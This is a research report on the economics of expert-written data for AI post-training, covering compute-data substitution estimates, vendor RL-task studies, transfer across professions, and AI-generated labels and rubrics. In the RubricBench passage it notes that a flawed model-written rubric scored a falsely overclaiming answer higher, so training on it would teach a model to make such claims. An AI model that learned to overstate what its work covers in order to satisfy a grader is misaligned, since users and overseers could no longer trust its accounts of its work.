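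Erdil and colleagues base their conclusion on comparing the cost of a task with the cost of the compute spent on it. They argue that a developer about to spend $2,400 of compute on a task would be foolish to buy a poor one for $100. They predicted that within about a year developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task, and that full-time specialists would replace automatic generation and large pools of low-paid contractors. Barber and Denain's interviewees, speaking about halfway through that year, put the usual price at $200 to $2,000. Prices had reached the level that Erdil and colleagues recommended when they made the prediction, but mostly not the level they predicted.

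The $2,400 estimate is probably too high. A list price includes the seller's profit, and ryan_greenblatt said the markup could easily be a factor of three. Removing a markup that large would cut the estimate to $800. Many of the tasks developers train on are also smaller than the ones in the calculation. Mechanize's cost of $7.50 per attempt is far above ryan_greenblatt's range of $0.10 to $1 for a long attempt at a hard software task. With 100 to 1,000 attempts, that range gives $10 to $1,000 of compute per task.

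Erdil and colleagues deliberately used the list price, including the markup. A developer that trains on its chips gives up the money it could have earned by using them to serve chatbot customers, and they count that lost income as the true cost. This argument is good when customers want more than the developer can supply, as when Anthropic rented extra compute at short notice. It is weaker when the chips would otherwise sit idle, or when the developer could sell the extra output only by cutting its price.

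Mechanize also sells what it argues developers should buy, and its post ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. That is a reason to check its numbers rather than dismiss them. ryan_greenblatt had separately suggested in a post that spending on an environment could reasonably come within a factor of ten of spending on the compute used to train on it. When a commenter pointed out Mechanize's argument, ryan_greenblatt agreed with its direction but thought its forecast for the average environment was too high, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, and in a later reply expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute.

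A more basic problem is that complementarity doesn't imply similar spending on compute and expert data. A car needs tires, but its owner spends less on the tires than on the car. In the production function, the ratio of spending depends on the weight a as well as on σ. If a is 0.9 and a developer uses equal amounts of both inputs, it spends nine times as much on compute as on expert data, whatever σ is.

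Erdil and colleagues claim only that spending on tasks and spending on compute should rise in proportion, not that they should be equal. But the formula gives proportional spending at σ = 1, where expert data never caps output. If expert data and compute were strong complements and compute were growing faster, spending on tasks would have to rise faster than spending on compute.

More compute makes a good task more valuable, as Mechanize's calculation illustrates, but this does not establish that compute and expert data are complements. The same thing happens when inputs can replace each other fairly easily. In the first example above, where compute rises 100-fold, the value of one more unit of expert data rises about ninefold even at σ = 2. Developers would then pay much more for a task even though expert data was not holding them back.

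The argument still gives a good reason to check tasks. Suppose that an extra review lowers the chance of a faulty task from 20% to 5%. If a faulty task wastes $2,400 of compute, the review saves $360 on average, enough to pay for nearly three hours of expert time at $130 an hour. If it wastes $800, the review saves $120, which pays for less than one hour. Longer attempts use more compute, so they justify more expert time per task. But a developer doesn't necessarily need more expert time in total, because it can also train on fewer tasks.

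### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

The closest thing to a measurement of σ is for a different kind of labor, AI companies' own staff. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied those staff and the compute they use for research. They wanted to know whether a shortage of compute would hold back AI systems that did AI research, so in their case labor might grow quickly while compute might not. The formula is symmetrical, so σ means the same thing whichever input grows faster.

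They estimated it from the choices that companies made as prices changed. A company that minimizes its costs will satisfy

log (compute / staff) = constant + σ × log (wage / price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. At that value, a company will use about six times as much compute per employee if wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is zero, compute per employee will stay the same.

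They then replaced the amount of research compute with the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the latest models, because a researcher in 2024 needed far larger experiments than one in 2016 to learn anything about the best models of the day. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

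Random error can't easily explain the gap between the two results. In the version that allows for uncertainty in the data, the range within two standard errors is about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate, entirely above 1, and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second, entirely below it. The results depend on how the input is defined because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies bought far more compute per employee, which looks like substitution if the input is compute, but like an effort to keep up with experiments' growing compute needs if the input is experiments.

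Neither version is convincing. If the baseline were right, adding the size of the companies' training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but it changed completely. The second version relies on a figure that Whitfill and Wu mostly had to assume. They had one report of how OpenAI divided its spending between research and training in 2024, and they applied its ratio, one to three, to every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments is therefore the same in all 27 observations. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio was steady, but they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if it changed much over the decade.

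Even a perfect estimate of σ would not apply to physicians writing rubrics. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts cover the companies' employees, including operations staff, but not the contractors who work for data vendors. The two groups also do different jobs. In a model of AI progress by Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, researchers and the compute for their experiments produce better algorithms, which then combine with training compute and data to produce capability. Whitfill and Wu's σ describes the first step, while expert data is an input to the second.

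Any estimate of σ for expert data depends on how the quantity of data is measured. Developers' purchases have clearly grown in hours, but they may have grown much less in tasks that the current model can't yet pass, since such tasks become harder to write as models improve. Two researchers using the same invoices could therefore find substitutes or complements, depending on which measure they chose.

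### Reading σ off scaling laws

Others have taken σ from scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to the results of training many models of different sizes. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, start from a common formula for a model's loss in predicting text:

loss = E + A/C^φ + B/D^φ

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, C is compute, D is data, and A and B are constants. With D fixed, unlimited compute removes only the middle term, so a shortage of data leaves a gap that more compute can't close. The two removable terms together behave exactly like the CES function with ρ = −φ. Zhang and Zhang set ρ at −0.2, which gives the σ of 0.83 in the tables above.

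They chose this value to represent the literature on scaling laws and did not estimate it from data on expert work. It also implies a milder limit than the typical exponents for dataset size, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put between 0.3 and 0.5. If φ is 0.3, σ is 0.77, and a 100-fold rise in compute raises output 42-fold instead of 49-fold. If φ is 0.5, σ is 0.67 and output rises 28-fold. The ceiling falls much more, from 100,000 to about 2,150 when φ is 0.3 and to 100 when φ is 0.5.

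Those exponents describe web text, where each new page is much like the last. An expert's task might help a model far more than web text of the same length, because the model can attempt it thousands of times and because it may cover a skill missing from the existing data. It might add nothing if the model already passes it.

A deeper problem is that any scaling law that adds separate terms for compute and data, with positive exponents, will make them complements whatever the experiments find. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) chose an equation of this type for the accuracy of image-recognition models, with terms for data, training steps and model size. They remarked that computer scientists "appear to implicitly assume" that these inputs are complements.

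Li and colleagues' work is still the closest of these studies to post-training, because they measured the effect of training an existing model further on a specific job. They varied the number of categories the model had to tell apart from 2 to 500, the number of example images per category from 13 to 1,300, and the size of the model from about 7,000 to 88 million parameters. Their equation predicted the results well, with an R² of 0.96 on observations they had held back. The assumption of complementarity is therefore compatible with the evidence, but an equation allowing easier substitution might have done no worse.

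Their results also suggest that σ varies across kinds of expert data. The fitted equation implies that 100 times as many examples would shrink the data term of the loss by about 9% with 2 categories and about 87% with 500. If language models behave similarly in post-training, experts' examples would matter most in work that depends on many fine distinctions, such as diagnosing rare diseases, and much less where the model only has to choose between two clear options.

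## How much capability does additional expert data buy?

The cleanest way to measure what expert data adds would be to train copies of one model on different amounts of it and change nothing else. Few published experiments do this with experts' work. The closest suggest that about a thousand good examples can improve a model markedly, but they don't show how much the next ten thousand would add, or how much training in one profession helps in another.

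### What a thousand examples can do

Three older results made small datasets look very effective. In 2022, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In 2023, a team led by Meta researchers trained a model called LIMA on only 1,000 demonstrations, most picked from internet forums. Judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. When the team gave a smaller model up to 16 times as many examples from a single source, its answers stopped improving.

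The s1 project did something similar for mathematics and science in 2025. Its researchers chose 1,000 problems from a pool of 59,000 for their quality, difficulty and variety, and trained a model with 32 billion weights on worked solutions to them. The model's scores on competition problems rose sharply, and training on the whole pool did little better. Google's Gemini wrote the solutions, so s1 is evidence for the value of careful selection more than of experts' answers.

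LIMA concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pre-training and that post-training mostly teaches it how to present what it knows. That fits the InstructGPT result. GPT-3 had far more capacity than the small InstructGPT model, but it tended to continue a prompt as if it were a web page, and people preferred the smaller model, which did what they asked.

Post-training can bring out existing abilities with little expert data, but teaching new skills may take more. A thousand demonstrations might teach a model to lay out a tax return the way an accountant would, but they can't cover every tax rule it failed to learn in pre-training.

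Later work also casts doubt on the idea that returns stop after a thousand examples. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites earlier research in which gains from demonstrations followed a power law, meaning that they continue but each further gain of the same size takes more examples. If errors fell with the 0.3 power of the number of examples, halving them would take about ten times as many examples, and halving them again would take about a hundred times the original number.

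### Demonstrations or preference judgments?

*Balancing the Budget* is the most systematic study of how to divide a fixed annotation budget. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models more than 1,000 times, on 100 to 20,000 examples, and varied the share of demonstrations from none to all, with preference judgments making up the rest. They tested summarizing, giving helpful answers, following instructions and solving grade-school math problems.

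With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, the best mix usually contained more preference judgments than demonstrations, often three to one. On three of the four skills, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained models often gave answers without showing their working, and direct preference optimization penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before preference training raised mathematics scores by 15 to 20%.

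Those results assume that both types of example cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues tried other price ratios and found that it was best to spend most of the money on demonstrations only when the budget was small or a demonstration cost much less than a comparison. In practice, a demonstration usually costs more. *WebGPT*'s contractors needed 15 minutes for a demonstration and 10 for a comparison. At that pace, 2,500 demonstrations and 7,500 comparisons would take 1,875 hours, while 10,000 demonstrations would take 2,500.

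These results are more useful for teaching a small model everyday skills than for deciding whether to buy physicians' time. Every model had fewer than 10 billion parameters, GPT-4o wrote some of the training data, and the study did not include RL tasks, which developers now buy in large numbers.

### Training on tasks that experts wrote

Most published results on expert-written RL tasks come from the companies that sell the tasks. Surge and Mercor have trained open-weight models on their contractors' tasks and tested the models on tasks held back from training.

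Surge has published two such studies. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) used about 900 prompts, mostly for business writing, scheduling and other office work. For each prompt, one expert wrote 10 to 40 criteria and a second reviewed them. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulated the customer-support department of a computer-parts retailer, with 23 software tools and over 2,500 linked records of customers, orders and products.

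Mercor's studies use the company's own test, introduced in the paper *APEX-Agents* (2026). The test has 480 tasks, divided equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Each task takes place in a simulated company full of documents and applications. Epoch AI calls the grading strict because a model must meet every criterion to pass, and reports that a professional would need an estimated 1.8 hours per task.

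*Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that Mercor and a partner, Applied Compute, first trained a model on 874 tasks. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes how they then trained a newer model on almost 2,000 tasks. *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (2026) reports Robinson's tests of that second model on other work. *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (Mercor, 2026) covers a third round, with 1,928 tasks and public training software.

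All the studies in the table are vendor studies.

| Study | Training tasks | Model | Result on held-out tasks | Result on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues, ComplexConstraints (Surge) | about 900, office work | Qwen3-4B | 57.9% to 73.4% of criteria met | +8.4 and +10.1 points on two tests of following instructions |
| Mehta and colleagues, CoreCraft (Surge) | 1,000, customer support | GLM 4.6 | 25.4% to 36.8% of tasks passed | +2.0 to +7.4 points on tests of using software tools |
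| Foody and colleagues, January (Mercor) | 874, law, banking and consulting | GLM 4.6 | pass rate nearly doubled from 3.8% | none given |
| Robinson, April (Mercor) | almost 2,000, same fields | GLM 4.7 | 17th to 4th on the leaderboard | +5.7 to +8.0 points on three tests |
| Mercor, September | 1,928, same fields | Qwen3.5-397B | 16.1% to 27.3% of tasks passed | better at command-line tasks, no change on academic questions |

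These are large gains for so few tasks. At the usual $200 to $2,000 each, 1,928 tasks would cost $0.4 million to $3.9 million. That is $35,000 to $345,000 for each of the 11 points the large Qwen model gained, not counting compute and engineers. Mercor does not state the tasks' actual cost. The other expenses can be much larger. Thomson Reuters, which sells information to lawyers, spent about $40 million developing its own pair of models, including experts' pay, but the final training run for the larger one cost under $450,000.

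The size of a gain also depends on how the work is scored. *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, from Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, reports that the trained model met 91.3% of rubric criteria but met all of them on only 12.6% of tasks. These figures are compatible because a model with an independent 91.3% chance of meeting each of 23 criteria would meet all 23 about 12% of the time. Surge's 15.5-point gain in criteria met could therefore correspond to a much smaller rise in finished work that a client would accept.

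Evidence from outside the large data vendors is narrower. In *From Numbers to Judgment* (2026), RL on finance tasks about listed European property companies raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 67.4% to 82.6% on companies it had not seen in training, with the biggest gains on tasks that required judgment. On data from later periods, the model started at 93.1% and gained only 2.5 points. In medicine, *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports better performance on hard HealthBench questions, but its experiments covered only that benchmark.

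It's also unclear how well the tests represent real jobs. Epoch AI notes that APEX-Agents used language models to make tasks harder, which may have made them less typical of bankers' and lawyers' daily work.

### How much of the gain comes from the experts?

None of the vendor studies in the table compares expert-written tasks with cheaper ones using the same model and compute, so any RL in a similar software setting might produce some of the improvement. In their CoreCraft study, Mehta and colleagues leave such comparisons to future work, proposing to train on simplified rubrics and synthetic tasks.

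In Mercor's September study, software repairs alone raised the average score of a smaller Qwen model from 22.7% to 28.7%. Before any training, Mercor's engineers fixed the tools that connect a model to its files, such as a presentation tool that returned nothing even when it had worked. Mercor estimates that a full pass through the training tasks would have raised the score by about as much without the repairs.

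The best single change to the algorithm added 3.9 points, while post-training as a whole added 10 to 12. Mercor argues from this that data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, but the 10 to 12 points came from the data, the algorithm and the compute together.

The starting models also make the gains harder to interpret. Kourabi and Patel believe that the developer of GLM 4.6 had already bought RL environments from vendors and that these contributed greatly to the model's abilities. If so, the gains from the CoreCraft tasks and Mercor's 874 tasks came on top of those from earlier expert data, which would be encouraging for anyone who plans to keep buying.

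The most useful evidence would be a curve of capability against the number of tasks. Foody and colleagues say that scores rose almost in a straight line during their January run, and infer that more data would keep helping. However, a model partway through a training run has had fewer updates as well as seen fewer tasks, so the curve can't separate the effects of the two. A straight line over 874 tasks is also weak evidence about the next 10,000, because most learning curves look straight over a short enough stretch.

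The February run could have tested the prediction, since it used about twice as many tasks, but it also switched from GLM 4.6 to GLM 4.7. To isolate the effect of the data, Mercor would have to train the same model separately on, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 of the tasks, with the same compute each time. It already has the tasks and the software.

### Does training in one profession help in another?

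Developers need far less expert time if training on one profession's tasks also improves performance in others. The US Labor Department's O*NET catalog lists 923 occupations in 22 job families. The table compares the case where every occupation needs its own tasks with the case where occupations in the same job family can share them, assuming that each task takes 10 expert hours and costs $1,300, including the vendor's margin.

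| Tasks needed per occupation or family | Separate tasks for 923 occupations | Shared tasks for 22 families |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 18 million hours, $2.4 billion | 0.4 million hours, $57 million |
| 20,000 | 185 million hours, $24 billion | 4.4 million hours, $570 million |

Developers now buy roughly 54 million hours of expert work a year. If training did not transfer between occupations, that supply could cover 2,000 tasks per occupation, but 20,000 would take more than three years at the current rate. Nobody knows which number is closer to what is needed. Mercor's dataset had about 640 tasks per occupation, and after training on that dataset, the large Qwen model still failed nearly three-quarters of the test.

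The most striking evidence of transfer comes from Robinson. Training on law, consulting and corporate finance raised the model's score on a separate test of professional reasoning from 52.5% to 58.2%. The score improved most in medicine, which the training data did not cover. The finance score fell slightly, though within the margin of error.

That pattern would be strange if the model had mainly learned facts about each profession. Robinson compared the original and trained models' answers and found that the trained model was more thorough. Asked for a plan of diagnostic tests, the original model chose the right categories but left out details that the trained model included, such as which veins to scan and whether a colonoscopy should include biopsies.

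Thoroughness is useful in any profession, but it also raises rubric scores because an answer with more details meets more criteria, so a rubric-based test may exaggerate the benefit of additional expert data. The same model also improved from 55.0% to 62.7% on GDPval, where judges compare whole pieces of work with those of professionals. This suggests that the benefit is real, but the result comes from a single run. The medical sample may also be small, since the first version of the reasoning test, described in *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), had only 50 cases per profession.

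Surge found that a model trained on customer support improved by 6.8 points on Toolathlon, a test that includes managing servers and grading students' assignments. Robinson's model gained 8.0 points on the same test after training on law, consulting and finance. Such different training sets would be unlikely to produce such similar gains if the gains depended on subject matter. More likely, both taught the models to persist through tasks with many steps. Surge's model took about 33 turns per task after training, up from 28, so some of its gain came with extra work on each task.

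Training a model on medical questions can also improve it in other fields. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), a model trained this way gained 7.4 points on hard finance problems, 5.6 on hard legal ones, and 13.2 in chemistry on another test. Much of the difference came from the quality of the grading, since a version trained with less carefully checked rewards gained only 1.2 points on the finance and legal test overall, compared with 6.6 for the full method. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) reports that three models trained on ordinary chat requests improved on difficult medical questions from HealthBench. Both projects used AI-made rewards, so their results don't show that experts were necessary.

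Some evidence suggests that training in one field has limited benefits in others. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but improve other abilities less. Mercor's trained models did no better on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, two sets of difficult academic questions, as one would expect if the training taught working habits and little new knowledge. Kourabi and Patel report that developers want a wider variety of tasks as well as more in each field, and that spending on photography, music and design has increased. Developers would have little reason to pay for this variety if tasks from a few professions were enough for all the others.

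The first one or two thousand tasks plausibly teach habits that carry over widely, such as checking sources and keeping track of instructions, so developers would need to buy that data only once. Knowledge specific to one occupation probably carries over much less, and published experiments have barely begun to measure how much of it a model needs from experts.

### Which occupations can anyone test?

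Measuring transfer to an occupation requires a test for that occupation. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates how many occupations have one. A language model matched the prompts of 29 benchmarks to the 18,797 tasks in O*NET, and Mercor counted a task as covered if it matched at least five prompts. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, in 208 of the 923 occupations.

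An occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered. The average occupation has about 20 tasks, and covered occupations have only four or five covered tasks each. Coverage is highest in computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) and law (5 of 7), and much lower in healthcare practitioner occupations (12 of 89). Six job families have no covered occupations. Mercor concludes that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

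Mercor sells the expert work that would fill these gaps, so it gains from making them look large. Its count is lower because it left out benchmarks that leading models already pass easily and limited the number from each job family, which mostly affects software engineering. Mercor acknowledges that any incomplete list of benchmarks will underestimate coverage.

The map also shows only which occupations public benchmarks test. A model might do an untested job well, and developers may have private training tasks for it. Still, the map helps explain why researchers have mostly checked whether skills transfer among law, finance, medicine and computing. They know far less about the middle-income office jobs, such as legal secretary and court clerk, that Mercor finds underrepresented.

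### Why the overall record can't settle it

The effect of expert data is hard to isolate in the history of frontier models. Developers' spending on experts has risen quickly, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, has climbed at a roughly steady rate since 2024. But over about the same period, spending on compute grew even faster than spending on experts, and RL became a central part of training.

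If spending on data and compute each grew by a constant percentage a year, a capability index that rose at a steady rate would track the logarithm of both. With only a few years of observations, an analyst could therefore attribute nearly all the progress to either one. The steady rate is consistent with expert data having added little, but also with the possibility that progress would have slowed without it.

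OpenAI's models come closer to a useful comparison. Kourabi and Patel say that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training. This rules out better pre-training as the explanation, but OpenAI was buying more expert data, using more RL compute and improving its methods at the same time. By contrast, they estimate that Google spent less than 5% as much compute on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pre-training it, and they credit Google's progress largely to bigger pre-training runs. Gains from pre-training can evidently replace some gains from post-training, though we can't tell from this comparison how much expert data each company used.

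Developers could find out more by removing half of the expert tasks from a training run and measuring how much worse the model performs. Some probably do this already, but they have good commercial reasons not to publish the results.

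## How far can AI-made data replace experts?

AI models can already do part of every job that developers hire experts for. They write worked examples, choose between answers, draft rubrics and generate RL tasks for a small fraction of an expert's price. The results are good when a program can check the work or when the model in training is still weak, but less good when a strong model has to improve at professional work.

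| Substitute | Expert work it replaces | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| AI preference labels | Choosing the better of two answers | Principles or instructions for the judging model |
| Distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) | Writing demonstrations | The data behind the stronger model |
| RL on problems a program can check | Demonstrating solutions and marking attempts | Problems with known answers |
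| Automatically generated RL tasks | Writing problems and graders | The code or documents that the tasks come from |
| Model-written rubrics | Writing scoring criteria | Often a reference answer or general guidance |

### AI preference labels

The best-known early case is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Its researchers wrote 16 short principles about avoiding harm. A model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content, then criticized each answer against one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. The model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge picked the one that fit a principle better. The researchers trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these choices and about 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness. Crowd workers rated the final model as less harmful than one trained on human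 labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

So AI labels replaced human judgments of harm but not of helpfulness, and the people replaced were crowd workers. In 2023, Google researchers also used AI labels to train models for summarization and helpful dialogue. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to a baseline model's summaries 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on the same number of human labels.

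Buyers need a comparison at equal cost rather than equal numbers, because AI labels cost so much less than human ones. Banerjee and colleagues made this comparison for preference data. They trained three open models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to give helpful answers and to summarize Reddit posts. For the synthetic data, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote the prompts and candidate answers, and a larger model voted 32 times on each pair. This cost about $0.01 per pair for helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries, nearly all of it for the votes. For human data, they assumed a price of $1.30 per pair, based on what an earlier Anthropic project had paid crowd workers.

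| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

An AI judge compared each trained model's answers with reference answers from a test set. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

Synthetic data did as well as human data or better at every budget where both were available. But its benefits leveled off within a few hundred dollars, and spending more could make results worse. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate for helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

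Models improved more slowly with human data than with synthetic data, but they kept improving as spending rose. The best human dataset for helpfulness had little effect at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human pairs. With 12,000 pairs, which cost $15,600, it reached 53%, still well below its best synthetic result.

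Price explains much of the helpfulness result. About 10,000 pairs cost $13,000 from people and $100 from models, and with that many pairs, the human data was at least as good for two of the three models. For summaries, synthetic data seems to have been better per pair as well as per dollar, but poor human judgment may not be the reason. The human dataset dates from 2020, and most of the summaries people compared came from OpenAI's models of the time. A model trained on the preferred summaries learns to imitate those older models' writing, even if people chose well.

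How people's preferences are collected also matters. One of the human datasets inferred them from the scores of Reddit comments, which can score well for being funny or well timed as well as for giving useful advice. Training on it made all three models worse.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of data, spending 95 to 99% of $13,000 on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones. The mixtures nearly always did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama's summaries, the mixtures won 52 to 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. This is strange, because at the 99% split the mixture contained almost as many human pairs as the pure human dataset, plus thousands of synthetic ones. The models trained on mixtures wrote by far the shortest summaries, so a clash of styles may partly explain the result. A developer could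 still gain by using human judgments only where the AI judge is unsure, but Banerjee and colleagues did not test this.

Their study offers little evidence about professional work. At the $130 an hour developers pay for a typical contractor, $1.30 buys 36 seconds, too little time for a physician to compare two treatment plans. A ten-minute comparison would cost about $22, more than 2,000 times as much as a synthetic pair, so a developer would buy it only if the physician had knowledge the AI judge lacked. The models were also small, so the ceiling on synthetic data may only reflect the limits of the 8-billion-parameter model that generated it. The win rates also depend on an AI judge, which agreed with two of the researchers on 66 to 78% of a small sample. On summaries, the two researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time.

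### Distillation and checkable problems

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the standard example of a model that learned to reason without demonstrations. DeepSeek gave a pre-trained model mathematics and programming problems, and simple programs checked whether its final answers were right and its reasoning was in the required format. Nobody marked the steps in its reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

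R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. DeepSeek therefore used demonstrations again to train R1, the version meant for users. It began with a few thousand worked solutions, some of which people had edited, and later used about 800,000 examples, mostly the model's own successful reasoning. R1-Zero shows that experts don't need to demonstrate solutions to checkable problems, but developers may still need experts to supply the problems, since people had written R1-Zero's training problems and worked out the answers.

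DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples for distillation. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME when trained to imitate them, but 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it directly with RL instead. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, large developers routinely distill their biggest models into cheaper ones, and Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models without permission.

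Distillation saves far more expert time for developers that are behind than for the leader. A follower can copy abilities that a competitor paid experts to help create. The leader has no stronger model to copy, so it has to use its own model's best attempts, and it needs some way to identify them.

Since R1-Zero, researchers have looked for checkable problems outside mathematics and code. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several such projects. One trained a model on 200,000 questions in fields including physics, finance and policy, and raised its score on a broad test of knowledge by ten points. Another used multiple-choice medical questions. These questions are easy to check because someone has reduced a professional problem to a short answer. Physicians treating patients have no list of answers to choose from, and much of their skill lies in working out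 what the question is.

Models can also create the problems. In mathematics, a model can write many problems and keep only those whose answers pass a check. In software, Banerjee and colleagues cite projects in which AI agents built entire programs with their tests, and others that generated working business tools backed by databases. This extends the pipelines that turn public GitHub projects into coding tasks, but it loses their starting point in problems that programmers actually had. A model may therefore invent tasks that are useless even though they can be solved and checked.

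### Can models write the rubrics?

If models could write rubrics as well as experts, developers could use RL in fields where no program can check an answer. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested this in medicine. They trained a small Qwen model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others, varying only how they scored its training attempts.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
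|---|---|
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Model-written rubrics, with no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI judge's grade from 1 to 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI judge's grade from 1 to 10 alone | 23.9% |
| Imitating expert answers, with no RL | 20.4% |

Model-written rubrics matched physicians' rubrics only when the model had a reference answer to work from. For HealthBench, physicians had supplied those answers, so the model took over the slower part of the experts' work, turning knowledge into criteria, but still relied on their knowledge.

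Even without reference answers, the model-written rubrics came within three points. When GPT-4o wrote them, the score was 34.2%, almost the same as with the physicians' rubrics. These gaps are too small to rank the methods with confidence. Gunjal and colleagues report 37.2% in another experiment that used model-written rubrics with reference answers, so changing the details of the experiment can affect the score as much as changing who writes the rubric.

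The same model, GPT-4o mini, also scored both the training attempts and the final test, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that model tends to score highly. *Rubricon* (2026) reports a newer experiment with the same weakness. Its system for generating and refining rubrics trained a better medical model than a rival system did, judged by physicians' criteria, but the experiment did not compare it with training on physicians' rubrics.

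In a smaller result, Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the criteria that penalized likely mistakes made no difference to the score. They think models are bad at writing such criteria because that requires predicting how an answer will go wrong. The double-dose criterion in the warfarin rubric was of this kind.

### Comparing model and expert rubrics directly

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written rubrics with human ones, with less encouraging results. It collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had people write criteria from the instructions alone. Seven AI judges picked the better answer 47 to 60% of the time when using rubrics they had written themselves, and 73 to 85% of the time when using the human rubrics.

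More computing didn't close the gap. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% when it sampled four rubrics and 46.8% when it sampled 32. The problem was that the rubrics left out important criteria. In one case, a user asked for a program that would convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric included credit for admitting that this was impossible. The model's rubric listed technical features instead, so an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything scored higher. Training on that rubric would have taught a model to make such claims.

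The size of this gap is partly due to Zhang and colleagues keeping difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. The judges would do better on ordinary answers. The pairs also came from general tasks, such as chat, coding and science questions, rather than professional work.

For medicine, the most informative comparison is *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026). They took GPT-5.6 Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions and had three other models write rubrics for them. Terra then edited each answer to try to satisfy every criterion in the model-written rubric. If that rubric captured what physicians wanted, the edited answer should also satisfy more of the physicians' criteria.

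Editing answers to meet model-written rubrics mostly didn't make them meet the physicians' criteria. With rubrics by Claude Opus 5, the edited answers met a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had failed. With the two other models' rubrics, the gain wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. But when Terra edited the answers to fail the model-written rubrics, they also failed 55 to 70% of the physicians' criteria that they had met before. Model-written rubrics could thus be used to detect a bad answer but gave little guidance on how to improve a good one.

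The very different starting points may explain why this seems to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' results. A weak model fails many obvious criteria, and any competent rubric will include those. Terra's answers already met most of the obvious criteria, which left the details that a particular physician had thought to include. If this explanation is right, model-written rubrics will replace experts less well as the model in training gets better. The explanation still needs a direct test with a strong model, because editing an answer is different from training a model.

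Some of the remaining criteria may also reflect one physician's preferences. Physicians disagree in over a fifth of cases about whether an answer meets a criterion, and they could easily disagree more about which criteria to write. The comparison doesn't include a second physician's rubric. If one also recovered only 11% of the missing criteria, the models would be doing as well as a physician.

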